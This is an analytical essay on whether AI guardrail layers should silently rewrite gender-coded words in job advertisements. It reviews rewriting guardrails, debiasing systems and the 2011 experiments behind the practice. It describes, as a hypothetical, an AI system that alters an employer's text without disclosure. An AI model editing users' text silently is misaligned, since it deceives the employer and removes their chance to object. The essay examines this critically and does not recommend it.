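# Gender-coded job advertisements and the evidence needed before AI systems silently rewrite text

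## What a rewriting layer does, and the argument for using one on job advertisements

A rewriting layer is a component of an AI system that changes the model's output, or the user's request, before the result reaches the user. Suppose an employer asks an AI system for an advertisement for a "competitive, driven" salesperson. The model uses those words, but a second component flags them and a third replaces them, so the employer receives an advertisement for a "motivated, hard-working" salesperson. Rewriting is silent when, as in this example, the operator of the system does not disclose the edit and the user has no way to see it.

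The motive for such an edit would come from social psychology. Researchers call wording gender-coded when it evokes a stereotype of men or women without naming a gender. "Competitive" and "dominant" are masculine-coded, for example, while "supportive" and "understanding" are feminine-coded. Studies published in 2011 reported that women find masculine-coded advertisements less appealing, and recruiters and the companies that sell them software now commonly advise removing such words. Justifying a machine that edits an employer's text without telling the employer requires several further claims.

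### How the layer works

Most guardrails, the filters that check a language model's inputs and outputs against a set of rules, only label text as safe or unsafe. A rewriting layer also repairs the text. *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that does both.

First the language model drafts an answer. An assessor, itself a small language model, then reads the user's query together with the draft and compares the pair with every policy it holds. Each policy starts as a plain-language description. The system converts the description into a small subspace of a larger mathematical space, with basis U_p, and converts the query and draft into a vector z of length 1 in the same space. The evidence that the draft breaks policy p is

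e_p = ‖U_pᵀz‖²,

which is the share of the vector's squared length that lies inside the policy's subspace. It runs from 0 to 1. From a summary of these scores the assessor produces its verdict. A safe draft goes to the user untouched. If the verdict is unsafe, the system looks up the descriptions of the highest-scoring policies and passes them to a rewriter, along with the query and the draft. The rewriter writes a new version and the same assessor scores it. A version that fails goes back for another attempt, and once a fixed number of attempts runs out the user gets a standard refusal.

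The assessor passed 99.1% of the flagged drafts after one rewrite, and only 0.1% ended in refusal. But these figures come from the system's own assessor, and Bei and colleagues had trained the rewriter on versions that this assessor passed with high confidence. Such training should produce a high pass rate whether or not the assessor is right. They also had two outside models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2, grade single rewrites from 1 to 4 on safety, on how much legitimate information survived, and on helpfulness where the request had a legitimate part. About 77% of rewrites scored at least 3 on everything that applied. The average for safety was 3.98, so the failures were mostly in what the rewrites lost or left unanswered. The samples behind the 99.1% and the 77% are not identical, so the gap is approximate, but its direction matters for any rewriting layer. If the assessor's policy were "no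 masculine-coded words", a near-perfect pass rate would mean that the words had been removed, but it would not measure who applied for the job.

Bei and colleagues tested PolicyMem on harms such as violence, privacy violations and hate, not on job advertisements, but extending it seems to take little work. When they added a new safety benchmark's policies only as descriptions, without labelled examples from that benchmark, detection reached 92% of the level they got from full training. In principle, an operator could add a rule about gendered wording by writing it down.

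A layer can also edit the request before the model answers it. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail that masks the words of a prompt one at a time to find those that most raise its estimate of danger, then replaces them with text that fits a "safe" label. A separate guard model checks the result, and the process repeats until the prompt passes or the edit budget runs out. On average, 60.7% of prompts ended up passing this check. In one example, a request for the best ways "to cause the end of the world" became a request for the best ways "to understand the concept of the universe", which is harmless but a different question. Applied to hiring, the same design would strip "competitive" from the employer's instructions before the model received them.

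Earlier work suggested that asking a model for inclusive text is not enough. *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements* (Borchers, Gala and colleagues, 2022) found no significant improvement from prompts that encouraged diversity, while further training on unbiased real advertisements reduced bias. The research system closest to the salesperson example is AutoRefine, which Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues built to rewrite job descriptions (*Foundation Models at Work*, 2025). One of its edits changed "maniacally focused on" to "dedicated to". AutoRefine adjusts the probabilities with which a small language model picks each next word. It learns which adjustments to make from a simulated matching engine, which finds the candidate profiles most similar to a rewritten description and compares their mix of gender and location with a target.

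Its results are mixed. Korkmaz and colleagues report an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the engine selects a group divided by the rate for the most-selected group, so 1 is parity. On job posts from the website Hacker News, the overall diversity score improved by 14%, but the ratio for women stayed at 0.84. With candidates from a public set of biographies, the gender gap in matching narrowed for four of five occupations, but women's impact ratio fell from 0.70 to 0.55. On data from a real hiring platform, the ratio for women rose from 0.618 to 0.668, but the combined diversity score got slightly worse. The p-value for the rise, meaning the probability of a result at least that favourable if rewriting did nothing, was 0.069, above the customary cut-off of 0.05. No one read these advertisements and decided whether to apply. Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on surrogate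 metrics, which are easy to measure and stand in for the result people care about.

### Four ways to intervene

A system that detects unwanted wording can respond in one of four ways, which differ in who decides on the final text and how much the user can see.

Blocking withholds the text. The guardrail in *Persona Guardrail* (2026), for instance, checks an agent's response just before delivery and can stop it there. The user at least knows that something is missing. But blocking has drawbacks, and *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that some of them are unavoidable. When no algorithm can decide whether a text breaks a policy, a filter that catches every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. Rewriting is attractive partly because the user still gets a text. Replacing the word "competitive" in a job advertisement seems mildly helpful, whereas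 refusing to write the advertisement because of that word would be absurd.

When software makes a visible suggestion, it marks a word and offers an alternative, and the user decides whether to accept it. The *Gender Bias Decoder* from NIJobs, a job site in Northern Ireland, suggests replacements for male-coded words but not for female-coded ones. NIJobs' reason is that research has not found the same harm from female-coded words.

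In a disclosed edit, the software changes the text by default and shows the user what it changed. The hiring company Weekday offers a tool that visibly rewrites flagged phrases, and its list of words to remove includes "competitive".

A silent edit can make the same change as a disclosed one, but the employer doesn't see it and so loses the chance to object. If the sales staff in the example compete for commission, "competitive" accurately described the job, and an employer who saw the proposed change would probably have put the word back.

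Real systems mix these approaches. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university assistant that answers questions about academic policy. The assistant automatically corrects minor violations in its drafts, rejects drafts with major ones, and offers clickable rewordings when a user's question is outside its scope.

### Whether any product does this silently

Bias is already a standard target for guardrails. Protect AI's *Bias Detection Scanner*, for example, scores a language model's output for biased statements. Large suppliers of personnel software also promote bias reduction for job advertisements. SAP's *Generate enhanced job descriptions using generative AI* lists reducing potentially biased language among the feature's benefits. The job site Indeed drafts whole descriptions, but presents them as suggestions that the employer can edit or replace.

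Textio, whose software helps companies write job posts and performance reviews, comes closest to silent rewriting. It puts a "Textio Verified" badge on newly generated text, including job posts, to show that the text has "already been screened for bias". Textio describes the screening as a scan of language-model results that removes bias. Users are therefore told that screening took place, but Textio mentions no list of changed words in its announcement of the badge. This general notice falls somewhere between a disclosed edit and a silent one.

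There appears to be no public record of a deployed AI product replacing gender-coded words in job advertisements without notice. Such products may still exist, since a company that edited silently would have little reason to document it, and developers have altered users' requests without notice in other settings, such as image generation. The salesperson's advertisement is best treated as a hypothetical case, although all the parts needed to build such a system exist and the motive is widely shared.

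### The argument in six premises

The case for the silent layer seldom appears in full. Written out, it runs as follows.

1. Masculine-coded wording makes jobs less appealing to women. This is a claim about readers' reactions, usually measured by asking them to rate an advertisement.
2. Software can detect and remove such wording. It has to tell coded uses of a word from innocent ones and leave the rest of the meaning intact.
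3. Removing it changes who applies. A woman may rate a job slightly lower and apply anyway, because she needs work or likes the salary.
4. The gain survives when most advertisements are rewritten. One employer's neutral advertisement may do well only because the others around it are not neutral.
5. The gain reaches hiring without offsetting harm. More applications from women help little if the employer hires the same people as before, or if the new text describes the job less accurately.
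6. The operator may make the change without telling the user.

If all six hold, an AI system should quietly take the masculine-coded words out of job advertisements.

Popular versions of the argument tend to skip steps. The Next Web reported that the mere presence of masculine words discourages women from applying, which treats premise 1, about appeal, and premise 3, about applications, as a single finding. NIJobs promises employers more applications if they replace male-coded language. Workday, a personnel-software company, says in *Building Bias-Free Talent Pipelines* that gendered language can deter candidates, then advises hiring teams to train generative models to recognize and remove it, while keeping humans in the loop. Catalyst, a non-profit that works for women's advancement, is more guarded. It cites the 2011 paper in its guidance on AI in hiring, but warns that AI systems without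 careful oversight can amplify existing biases at scale.

Scale is also why premise 4 belongs on the list. Indeed reported in 2024 that employers had used its generator on more than 7.5 million jobs that year. An experiment that changes one advertisement and leaves the rest of the market alone does not test the effect of applying one rule to millions of them.

The argument depends on all six premises, so its conclusion is less certain than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%. The premises are surely not independent, so this figure is only an illustration. A visible suggestion is much easier to justify, because it does not depend on premise 6 and the employer can ignore it when the software misreads a word.

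Another argument for editing job advertisements is that their wording could bias language models if employers use them to screen candidates, even if no woman minds the wording herself. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports an audit of models simulating recruiters and job seekers. Agentic vocabulary (words about assertiveness and achievement) and communal vocabulary (words about helping and relationships) shifted the models' gender bias, and the paper recommends auditing the wording of postings. But the fault would then lie in the screening model, and correcting it is an obvious alternative to rewriting every advertisement.

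### Reading the numbers

Several of the premises concern the size of an effect as well as its direction, and studies report size in different units. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If women rate a job 4.8 out of 7 on average after reading a neutral advertisement and 4.5 after reading a masculine-coded one, with a standard deviation of 1.5, then d is 0.2, which is conventionally considered small (0.5 is medium and 0.8 large). If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 58% of the women who read the neutral version would rate the job above the average for the masculine version, compared with 50% if wording made no difference.

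Studies usually report results about applicants in percentage points. If women's share of applicants rises from 30% to 33%, it has risen by 3 percentage points, or by 10% of its starting value. The 10% figure sounds larger but describes the same change.

A confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repeated studies. If a study estimates a gain of 3 points with an interval from −1 to 7, the data fit a small loss, no change or a substantial gain, so the study has not shown that wording is irrelevant. An interval from −0.5 to 0.5 points would come close to showing that.

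## The 2011 studies that started the practice

The usual source for the first premise, that masculine-coded wording makes jobs less appealing to women, is *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality*, by the social psychologists Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011). The paper reported two counts of words in real advertisements and three experiments on students. Bem and Bem had already shown in 1973 that women were less interested in jobs advertised explicitly for men, and *The impact of the wording of employment advertisements on students' inclination* (2010) cites earlier findings that women are more inclined than men to apply when an advertisement asks for stereotypically feminine traits. Gaucher and colleagues proposed that scattered words such as "lead" and "challenge" could discourage women even when employers did not intend it.

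### Masculine words in real advertisements

The two word counts were used to compare two theories about where such wording comes from. According to social dominance theory, institutional practices keep powerful groups in their position, whether or not anyone plans it. According to social role theory, people infer traits from the jobs they see men and women doing, so they describe a field in words associated with whichever gender is the majority in it. Both theories predict extra masculine words in male-dominated fields, but only social role theory clearly predicts extra feminine words in female-dominated fields.

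In Study 1, Gaucher and colleagues analyzed 493 advertisements from Canada's two leading job sites. These covered six male-dominated occupations, from plumber (1% women) to computer programmer (26%), and five female-dominated ones, from human resources professional (71%) to administrative assistant (97%). Software counted words from a masculine list and a feminine list, both drawn from earlier research on stereotypes. Masculine words made up 0.97% of the text in advertisements for male-dominated occupations and 0.70% in those for female-dominated ones (d = 0.40). Feminine words made up 0.57% and 0.67% respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant.

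Study 2 repeated the count on 3,640 advertisements for student work placements at the University of Waterloo, grouped by the faculty whose students the employer wanted. Masculine words made up 1.12% of the text for male-dominated faculties such as engineering and 0.91% for female-dominated ones such as arts (d = 0.24). The share of feminine words was nearly the same, at 0.67% and 0.65%.

The difference in masculine words therefore appeared in two quite different samples, but it is small. In a 300-word advertisement, the gap in Study 1 is less than one word. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), which examines how language models judge matched résumés, still cites the paper for this pattern.

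Gaucher and colleagues took the lack of a difference in feminine words as support for social dominance theory. Study 1 is weak evidence for that, because feminine words leaned in the direction social role theory predicts. When they ranked occupations by the exact share of men instead of splitting them into two groups, the p-value for feminine words was .06. Study 2 is better evidence, because its sample was much larger and there was almost no gap. For a rewriting layer, where the words come from matters less than how they affect readers, which a word count can't measure.

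### Three experiments on students

For the experiments, Gaucher and colleagues wrote advertisements of 70 to 115 words for six jobs: engineer, plumber, nurse, administrative assistant, real estate agent and retail sales manager. They wrote a masculine and a feminine version for each job. The masculine engineer advertisement described the firm as "dominant" and "determined to stand apart from the competition", while the feminine one described it as "committed to understanding the engineering sector intimately".

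Forty-three psychology students in Study 3 read one advertisement for each job, three in the masculine version and three in the feminine, and estimated what percentage of people in that position at that company were women. Their estimates averaged 43% for the masculine versions and 49% for the feminine ones. Both printed figures are slightly low, apparently because the conversion divides a 0-to-20 scale by 21, but the gap of about 6 points is right. Men and women drew much the same inference from the wording.

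Study 4 used the same advertisements to measure job appeal. After exclusions, 63 women and 33 men rated each job from 1 to 7 on six statements, including "This job is appealing" and "This company would be a good employer". In Study 5, 118 women each read one advertisement, for a real estate agent, in one of its two versions. A footnote describes a further sample, in which 36 women and 37 men read all six advertisements and rated each job's appeal with a single question. The table shows the women's average ratings, with confidence intervals calculated from the reported means and test statistics.

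| Sample | Women | Masculine version | Feminine version | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 4, six advertisements each | 63 | 4.16 | 4.50 | 0.34 | 0.08 to 0.60 |
| Study 5, one advertisement each | 118 | 3.86 | 4.34 | 0.48 | 0.06 to 0.90 |
| Footnote sample, six advertisements each | 36 | 3.89 | 4.31 | 0.42 | 0.02 to 0.82 |

In Study 4 the standard deviations were 1.41 and 1.42, so Cohen's d = 0.34 / 1.415 ≈ 0.24, a small effect. In Study 5 they were 1.22 and 1.07, which combine to about 1.15, so d = 0.48 / 1.15 ≈ 0.42, a nearly medium effect. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 59% of women in Study 4 and 66% in Study 5 would rate the feminine version above the average for the masculine one.

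The agreement between the three samples is considerable evidence that wording has an effect. If it had none, three gaps this large in the same direction would turn up by chance less than once in a thousand attempts. But each result alone is only just significant, with p-values between .01 and .04, and the lower end of every interval is close to zero. If the true gaps were exactly those in the table, repeating the three studies at the same size would give three significant results only about a quarter of the time. This rough calculation suggests that the published gaps are more likely to be too large than too small, though it doesn't imply that anyone did anything wrong. In Study 4, Gaucher and colleagues also dropped two participants as outliers without giving the rule they used.

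Participants in Study 4 also ranked the six jobs, with 6 as the most appealing. Women gave the masculine versions an average rank of 3.25 and the feminine versions 3.75, half a place apart. The occupation mattered far more, as women ranked engineer and plumber at 2.58 on average, about 1.4 places below the other jobs. Wording affected male- and female-dominated jobs about equally.

Study 4 casts doubt on Gaucher and colleagues' conclusion that wording mainly affects women. Men rated the masculine versions 4.61 and the feminine ones 4.22, a gap of 0.39 in the opposite direction to the women's and slightly larger. In the rankings, the men's gap was half a place, the same size as the women's. The men's results were not statistically significant, but there were only 33 men. The 37 men in the footnote sample showed no significant preference, which supports the original conclusion. However, Gaucher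 reported in her thesis, *Institutional-level Contributors to Inequality*, that men preferred the masculine versions in two experiments. If men react in the opposite way to women, an edit that attracts women may put some men off, and women's share of applicants could rise without many more women applying.

After the students had read the advertisements, Gaucher and colleagues asked them what had influenced their opinions, and nobody mentioned the wording. This makes it less likely that they guessed the purpose of the study and answered to please the researchers. It doesn't quite prove the effect was unconscious, since a reader may notice that a firm sounds boastful and still explain her rating by saying she has no interest in plumbing.

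### Eight words in a hundred

The test advertisements were much more heavily coded than real ones. On average, masculine words made up 8.40% of the masculine versions and 0.15% of the feminine versions. The natural difference, between male- and female-dominated occupations in Study 1, was 0.97% against 0.70%. The ratio of the two gaps is

(8.40 − 0.15) / (0.97 − 0.70) = 8.25 / 0.27 ≈ 30.6.

The gap from Study 2 gives a ratio of about 39 instead. This ratio still omits part of the contrast, because the feminine versions also contained 6.86% feminine words and the masculine versions contained none. If we subtract the feminine share from the masculine share in each kind of text, the two kinds differ by about 15.1 percentage points in the experiments and 0.37 in Study 1, so the experimental contrast is about 41 times the natural one.

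A rewriting layer would somewhat more than close the natural gap, taking a typical advertisement in a male-dominated field from about 1% masculine words to none. That is roughly an eighth of the change in masculine words that the students saw. If appeal changed in proportion to the number of masculine words, women's ratings would rise by 0.04 to 0.06 points on the seven-point scale (d = 0.03 to 0.05). Detecting an effect that small would require thousands of readers.

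This estimate assumes that the harm is proportional to the number of such words. One "dominant" in the opening line might cause most of the harm, in which case removing it would help more than the estimate suggests. Or readers might not react until an ad contains many such words. Gaucher and colleagues tested only one amount of such wording, so their data can't separate these possibilities, and they asked for research on the smallest amount that matters.

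They also defended the strength of their wording by pointing out that some real advertisements contain up to 8% gendered words. But they conceded that these may be outliers. With an average near 1% and a standard deviation below 1 point, such advertisements must be very rare. They also argued that job seekers read dozens or even hundreds of advertisements, so a weak bias across 50 of them might add up to the same exposure as a strong bias across six.

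Gaucher and colleagues thought a woman might gradually lose interest in a whole occupation, and the accumulated effect of many advertisements could explain this. Accumulation does little to support the claim about a single advertisement, because the students rated each job right after reading about it, and in Study 5 they read only one advertisement. If the harm builds up over many advertisements, an employer who rewrites one of them removes only a small part of it.

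### What the two versions compared

None of the experiments included a neutral version. A gap of 0.34 points could therefore mean that masculine words put women off, that feminine words attracted them, or both. The researchers described the result both ways. They wrote in the paper's abstract that women found masculine-worded jobs less appealing. In Duke University's press release, *Employment ads perpetuate traditional gender roles, study finds* (2011), Friesen said that feminine wording made traditionally male-dominated jobs more appealing to women.

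In the salesperson's advertisement, the layer replaces "competitive" with "motivated", which is on neither list. If the students were responding mostly to the feminine words, that edit would have little effect. A layer could also insert feminine words, but it would then be adding claims about the job that the employer never made.

The two versions also differed in what they offered. In the real estate advertisement, the feminine firm promised to "help nurture and develop your sales talents" and offered an "excellent compensation package". The masculine firm promised to "facilitate the acquisition of your sales abilities" and offered a "competitive" package. The feminine advertisement for an administrative assistant mentioned work/life balance, while the masculine one mentioned impressive salaries and an office hierarchy. A reader could reasonably prefer one of these jobs for reasons unrelated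 to stereotypes.

If the masculine versions simply described worse jobs, men should have disliked them too, but the men in Study 4 leaned toward preferring them. This only partly separates the effect of wording from that of job content, because men and women may differ on average in how much they value work/life balance or a supportive employer. Study 5, which found the largest gap, had no men for comparison.

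### Anticipated belonging

Gaucher and colleagues also proposed that masculine wording makes a job less appealing to women because it suggests that the workplace has many men, which leads women to expect to fit in less well. They measured anticipated belonging with four statements, including "I could fit in well at this company". In Study 5, women averaged 3.71 after reading the masculine version and 4.09 after reading the feminine one.

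To connect belonging with appeal, they used mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides the effect of a cause into a part that runs through some intermediate variable and a part that does not. The part that runs through belonging is the product of two estimated links:

(wording → belonging) × (belonging → appeal) = −0.19 × 0.67 ≈ −0.13.

In standardized units, the total effect of masculine wording on appeal was −0.21. Belonging appeared to account for about 60% of that effect, although the 95% interval for its part ran from −0.24 to −0.01 in the same units.

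Women were randomly assigned the wording they read, but not whether they felt they would belong, so only the link from wording to belonging comes from an experiment, not the link from belonging to appeal. Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, explains the problem with an imagined calculus class. Suppose a teacher gives weekly quizzes to a randomly chosen group, and their grades improve. A researcher wants to know whether the quizzes worked by making students study longer. But students who love mathematics study longer anyway, and also do better for other reasons. Mediation analysis wrongly attributes all of their better grades to study time, so it can find that study time explains the benefit of the quizzes even when it explains none of it.

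The same thing could easily happen with job advertisements. A woman who has always wanted to sell houses will tend to agree both that she would fit in and that the job is appealing, whatever the wording. The two sets of statements are also close in meaning and appeared on the same questionnaire. Causation might even run the other way, if liking a job makes it easier for people to imagine themselves there. The analysis in Study 4 is even weaker because its starting variable was the reader's gender, which no experimenter can assign.

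Gaucher and colleagues considered another explanation, that masculine wording makes women doubt their ability to do the job. Women in Study 5 rated their own skill at 4.89 on average after reading the masculine version and 4.99 after the feminine one, and the researchers concluded that perceived skill was not the reason. The 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the reported means and standard deviations, runs from about −0.3 to 0.5, so it includes an effect as large as the 0.38-point effect on belonging.

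A better test would alter readers' sense of belonging directly. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* recommends experiments that add or remove features of the treatment so that only some mechanisms are involved. Researchers could, for instance, keep the masculine wording and add a sentence saying that half the team are women. If the job regained its appeal, the belonging explanation would have much better support.

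Doubts about the mechanism don't weaken the main finding, because the researchers also randomly assigned which version each woman rated for appeal, but they do affect the choice of remedy. If women lose interest because they infer that few women work there, the employer can address that inference openly with facts about the workplace. The inference has some basis, because ads in fields with more men contained slightly more masculine words in both word counts. In the press release, Gaucher said that companies using highly masculine wording may be just as welcoming to women as to men. Editing out that wording would remove a misleading signal if the company is equally welcoming, but an accurate one if the wording reflects how people there behave.

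### From ratings to hiring advice

The participants were psychology students at a Canadian university who took part for course credit, and none of them applied for a job. Gaucher and colleagues wrote that real job seekers could pay closer attention to wording because they want to find the right job, or they could ignore it and apply for everything in their field. They recommended that future studies include "a true behavioral measure".

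Gaucher and colleagues also worried about what happens after women apply. Earlier research by Rudman and Glick suggested that feminizing a job description can add an unstated requirement to be warm, which counts against assertive women. Feminine wording might then attract more women but make assertive women less likely to be hired, so Gaucher and colleagues wanted thorough research on wording in recruitment and hiring before anyone made strong policy recommendations.

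The recommendations came anyway, often in stronger terms than the paper's. Matfield writes in *Gender Decoder for Job Ads*, a description of her website for checking advertisements, that research has shown that masculine-coded language "puts women off applying". Guidance from the University of Oregon cites the 2011 paper and presents her tool as a way to find unconscious bias in an advertisement and encourage a broader response. Harvard's Gender Action Portal, a collection of research for policymakers and employers, lists the paper as a randomized controlled trial with 257 undergraduates. The label is fair because the experiments assigned wording at random, but someone looking for hiring policies could easily think the trial measured applications.

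In HR Reporter's *‘Male-wanted’ job ads*, Gaucher later called removing incidental masculine words "a step in the right direction" and also recommended that employers state family-friendly policies, such as flexible hours and child care, in the advertisement. Removing such words seems reasonable for an employer editing her own text, since it takes almost no effort and she knows what the job involves.

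Gaucher says in The Manitoban's *The language of belonging* that industry has used the findings to build tools that identify gendered wording, and that some of these tools suggest alternatives. The Gender Decoder counts words from the 2011 lists. Gaucher and colleagues compiled those lists to compare averages across hundreds of advertisements, which is much easier than judging a single one.

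## Whether software can tell which text is gender-coded

The second premise is that software can detect masculine-coded wording and remove it without damaging the rest of the text. Most tools that attempt this start from the two word lists that Gaucher and colleagues published in 2011, which contain 42 masculine and 40 feminine entries. Some entries are whole words, such as "kind" on the feminine list. Others are stems that match any ending, such as "compet*" on the masculine list, which covers "competitive", "competing" and "competition".

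### From word list to verdict

Gaucher and colleagues needed only the percentage of listed words in each text, which a program called LIWC calculated. A tool that judges a single advertisement also has to reach a verdict. It splits the text into words and counts those that match an entry on either list. It can then divide each count by the length of the text, so that long advertisements don't score higher just for being long, and subtract one result from the other. With M masculine matches and F feminine matches in a text of N words, the result is

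score = 100 × (M − F) / N,

which is positive if masculine words predominate. A threshold then turns the score into a label.

Some tools skip steps. The University of Oregon describes the output of Matfield's Gender Decoder as mainly a tally of masculine and feminine words. The *gender decoder* from Compono, which sells hiring software, uses the difference M − F without dividing it. A difference of zero counts as balanced, one or two as a subtle lean, three to five as coded, and six or more as strongly coded.

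Take this 40-word advertisement:

> We want a competitive salesperson to lead our Bristol team. You will support customers and understand their needs. People who enjoy a challenge do well here. We offer competitive pay and sales leads from our website.

Software that counts every match finds five masculine words ("competitive" twice, "lead", "challenge" and "leads") and three feminine ones ("support", "understand" and "kind"). The score is 100 × (5 − 3) / 40 = 5, and by Compono's thresholds the advertisement leans subtly masculine. But three of the eight matches are mistakes. "Competitive pay" describes the salary, "sales leads" are potential customers, and "kind" in "kind of person" means "type". The rating depends on which of these mistakes the software corrects.

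| Matches that the software ignores | Masculine | Feminine | Score | Label by Compono's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 5.0 | Subtly masculine |
| "kind" | 5 | 2 | 7.5 | Masculine-coded |
| "competitive pay", "sales leads" | 3 | 3 | 0 | Balanced |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | Subtly masculine |

Part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, can tell the noun "kind" from the adjective and the noun "leads" from the verb. It can't separate the two uses of "competitive", because both are adjectives.

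The result also depends on the rule for classifying the advertisement. An advertisement with five masculine matches and three feminine ones is masculine if the larger count wins, but neutral if the tool ignores gaps smaller than three. Length can also change the result if the tool scores the difference per 100 words. If the employer adds 40 words about the pension and the office, none of them on either list, the score falls from 5 to 2.5 while the difference stays at two. A tool with a threshold of 4 on the score would then classify the advertisement differently.

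The example contains far more listed words than a real advertisement would, but real advertisements are no easier to judge. At the 2011 averages for male-dominated occupations, a 300-word advertisement contains about three masculine words and two feminine ones. One wrongly counted word can therefore produce a tie or double the gap.

In *Investigating Gender Bias in STEM Job Advertisements*, Dikshit, Bouamor and Habash (2024) also distinguish "competitive" as a description of a team member from its use in "competitive remuneration". They then labeled 6,031 advertisements for academic jobs in science and engineering. When they counted words from the 2011 lists, they classified 59% of the advertisements as agentic, or masculine-coded, 25% as communal and 16% as balanced. They also converted each sentence into a vector representing its meaning, averaged the vectors for each advertisement, and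 sorted the averages into three clusters. With this method, 21% were agentic, 79% were balanced and almost none were communal.

The second method takes context into account, but its labels can still be wrong. Dikshit and colleagues called one cluster agentic because it had the largest number of masculine words from the 2011 list, but one of the advertisements in that cluster asks for someone "collaborative and collegial".

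### Four tools and 160,000 advertisements

*Towards gender-inclusive job postings* (Mihaljević, Müller and colleagues, 2022), a German study, is the largest comparison of such tools. It examined four, all of which draw on research into agentic and communal traits and refer to the 2011 paper. FührMINT is a free decoder from the Technical University of Munich, BetterAds and 100W are commercial products, and Stafff was a start-up's free online checker. The researchers collected 160,246 advertisements from three job sites in late 2020, but Stafff went offline during the study, so only 86,132 went through all four tools. The table shows how each tool labeled those 86,132 advertisements.

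| Tool | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| FührMINT | 74% | 17% | 9% |
| BetterAds | 12% | 82% | 6% |
| 100W | 16% | 82% | 2% |
| Stafff | 34% | 44% | 22% |

All four tools gave the same label to 11.6% of the advertisements, and at least three agreed on 55.3%. Much of this agreement could be chance. If each tool had assigned labels at random in the proportions shown, all four would have agreed on about 5% of advertisements and at least three on about 46%. BetterAds and 100W agreed on a little over 70%, close to the 69% or so expected by chance from two tools that each label 82% of advertisements masculine.

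Mihaljević and colleagues also tried an easier test that doesn't depend on thresholds. They drew 1,000 random pairs of advertisements, recorded which one each tool scored as more feminine, and repeated this ten times. All four tools gave the same answer for about 26% of pairs. FührMINT and 100W agreed most often, on 63%. Stafff and BetterAds agreed on 50%, which is roughly what chance would produce.

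Some of the disagreement comes from the dictionaries. Translating and extending the English lists involved many choices, and the vast majority of the words the tools flagged appear in only one tool's dictionary. "Teamfähigkeit" (teamwork skills) is among the five most frequent feminine matches for FührMINT and 100W, but among the five most frequent masculine ones for BetterAds. FührMINT counts "Selbstvertrauen" (self-confidence) as feminine, perhaps because it contains the German word for trust, while BetterAds and 100W count it as masculine.

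FührMINT makes more errors because it looks for stems anywhere inside a word. It finds "leit", from the verb for leading, in "Gleitzeit", which means flexible working hours. A rewriting layer that acted on this match could delete a benefit that Gaucher recommends advertising. One of FührMINT's five most frequent masculine matches is "Führerschein", a driver's license, which contains another stem for leading. FührMINT also counts "Pflegefachkraft", a nursing professional, once as masculine and once as feminine, because it contains stems for both strength and care.

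BetterAds and 100W use more advanced language processing, and their matches are more plausible. Language models have improved greatly since then and can easily tell flexible hours from leadership, or "mean" as in average from "mean" as in unkind. A rewriting layer built today would probably avoid most such mistakes. But a model can't determine whether teamwork skills are masculine or feminine by reading the text better, because that depends on how people respond to the words.

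The thresholds are just as arbitrary. On a scale where higher scores are more feminine, 100W classifies only scores from 0.85 to 0.9 as neutral, while the other tools place neutrality at the midpoint. Mihaljević and colleagues recalculated the results using the difference between the two counts divided by their sum, with zero as neutral. Every advertisement that 100W had rated neutral became feminine, as did half of those it had rated masculine. 100W also labels a text with no gendered words as masculine, whereas the other three label it neutral, so 100W would still rate an advertisement masculine after a rewriting layer had deleted every gendered word.

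The tools agree more on averages across many advertisements. FührMINT, BetterAds and 100W all gave health, care and social services one of the highest shares of feminine labels. All three also labelled advertisements for leadership positions masculine more often than others, with FührMINT doing so for 41% of leadership advertisements and 8% of the rest. But a rewriting layer has to judge each advertisement separately, and at that level the tools agree only slightly more often than they would by chance.

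These results can't be used to pick the best tool either. That would require a set of advertisements with measured effects on real applicants, and Mihaljević and colleagues knew of none. They also knew of no research showing that feminine words neutralize masculine ones, though any score based on subtracting the count of one from the other depends on that assumption.

### Word lists as a measure of success

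Despite these problems, researchers who build systems to write or correct advertisements have used word lists to judge their own results. Borchers and colleagues, who worked with the language model GPT-3, defined bias as the average of four word counts divided by the length of the text. The four counts covered words from the 2011 masculine list, superlatives, words an earlier study had rated as gender-laden, and words rated for qualities such as dominance.

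Researchers collected real advertisements for 15 occupations and selected the tenth with the lowest bias scores for each, 127 in all. They then trained GPT-3 further on these examples. Its new advertisements scored 41.8% lower than those of the unmodified model. Training on all the real advertisements lowered the score by 17.1%, and training on the most biased tenth raised it by 9%.

These results show that a model can pick up the vocabulary of a small set of examples. But Borchers and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same score to select the examples and to grade the outcome. The formula also favors longer advertisements, because extra sentences about salary or duties dilute the gendered words. Advertisements from the retrained models averaged 260 words, against 82 for the original model. Length may account for some of the improvement with both the low-bias examples and the full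 set, but it can't explain why the low-bias examples worked better. Borchers and colleagues say that their experiments can't show whether lower-scoring advertisements attract a more diverse group of applicants.

Hu, Al-Ani and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Gender Bias in Job Advertisements With Text-Level Bias Mitigation*, tried to calculate a correction for each advertisement. They combined the 2011 lists with two other inventories and divided the words into strongly and weakly masculine and strongly and weakly feminine groups. Using 100,000 advertisements, they then fitted an equation that predicts a bias score from the number of words in each group:

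bias = −0.144 + 0.158 SM + 0.007 WM − 0.182 SF − 0.144 WF.

Here SM is the number of strongly masculine words, WF the number of weakly feminine ones, and so on. Positive scores are masculine. For each advertisement, an algorithm searches for word counts that bring the score to zero while staying close to the original counts.

The average size of the bias score, ignoring its sign, fell from 0.41 to 0.06. A drop was almost inevitable, because the algorithm is designed to bring this score to zero and Hu and colleagues used the same score to measure success. The small remainder presumably comes from rounding to whole words.

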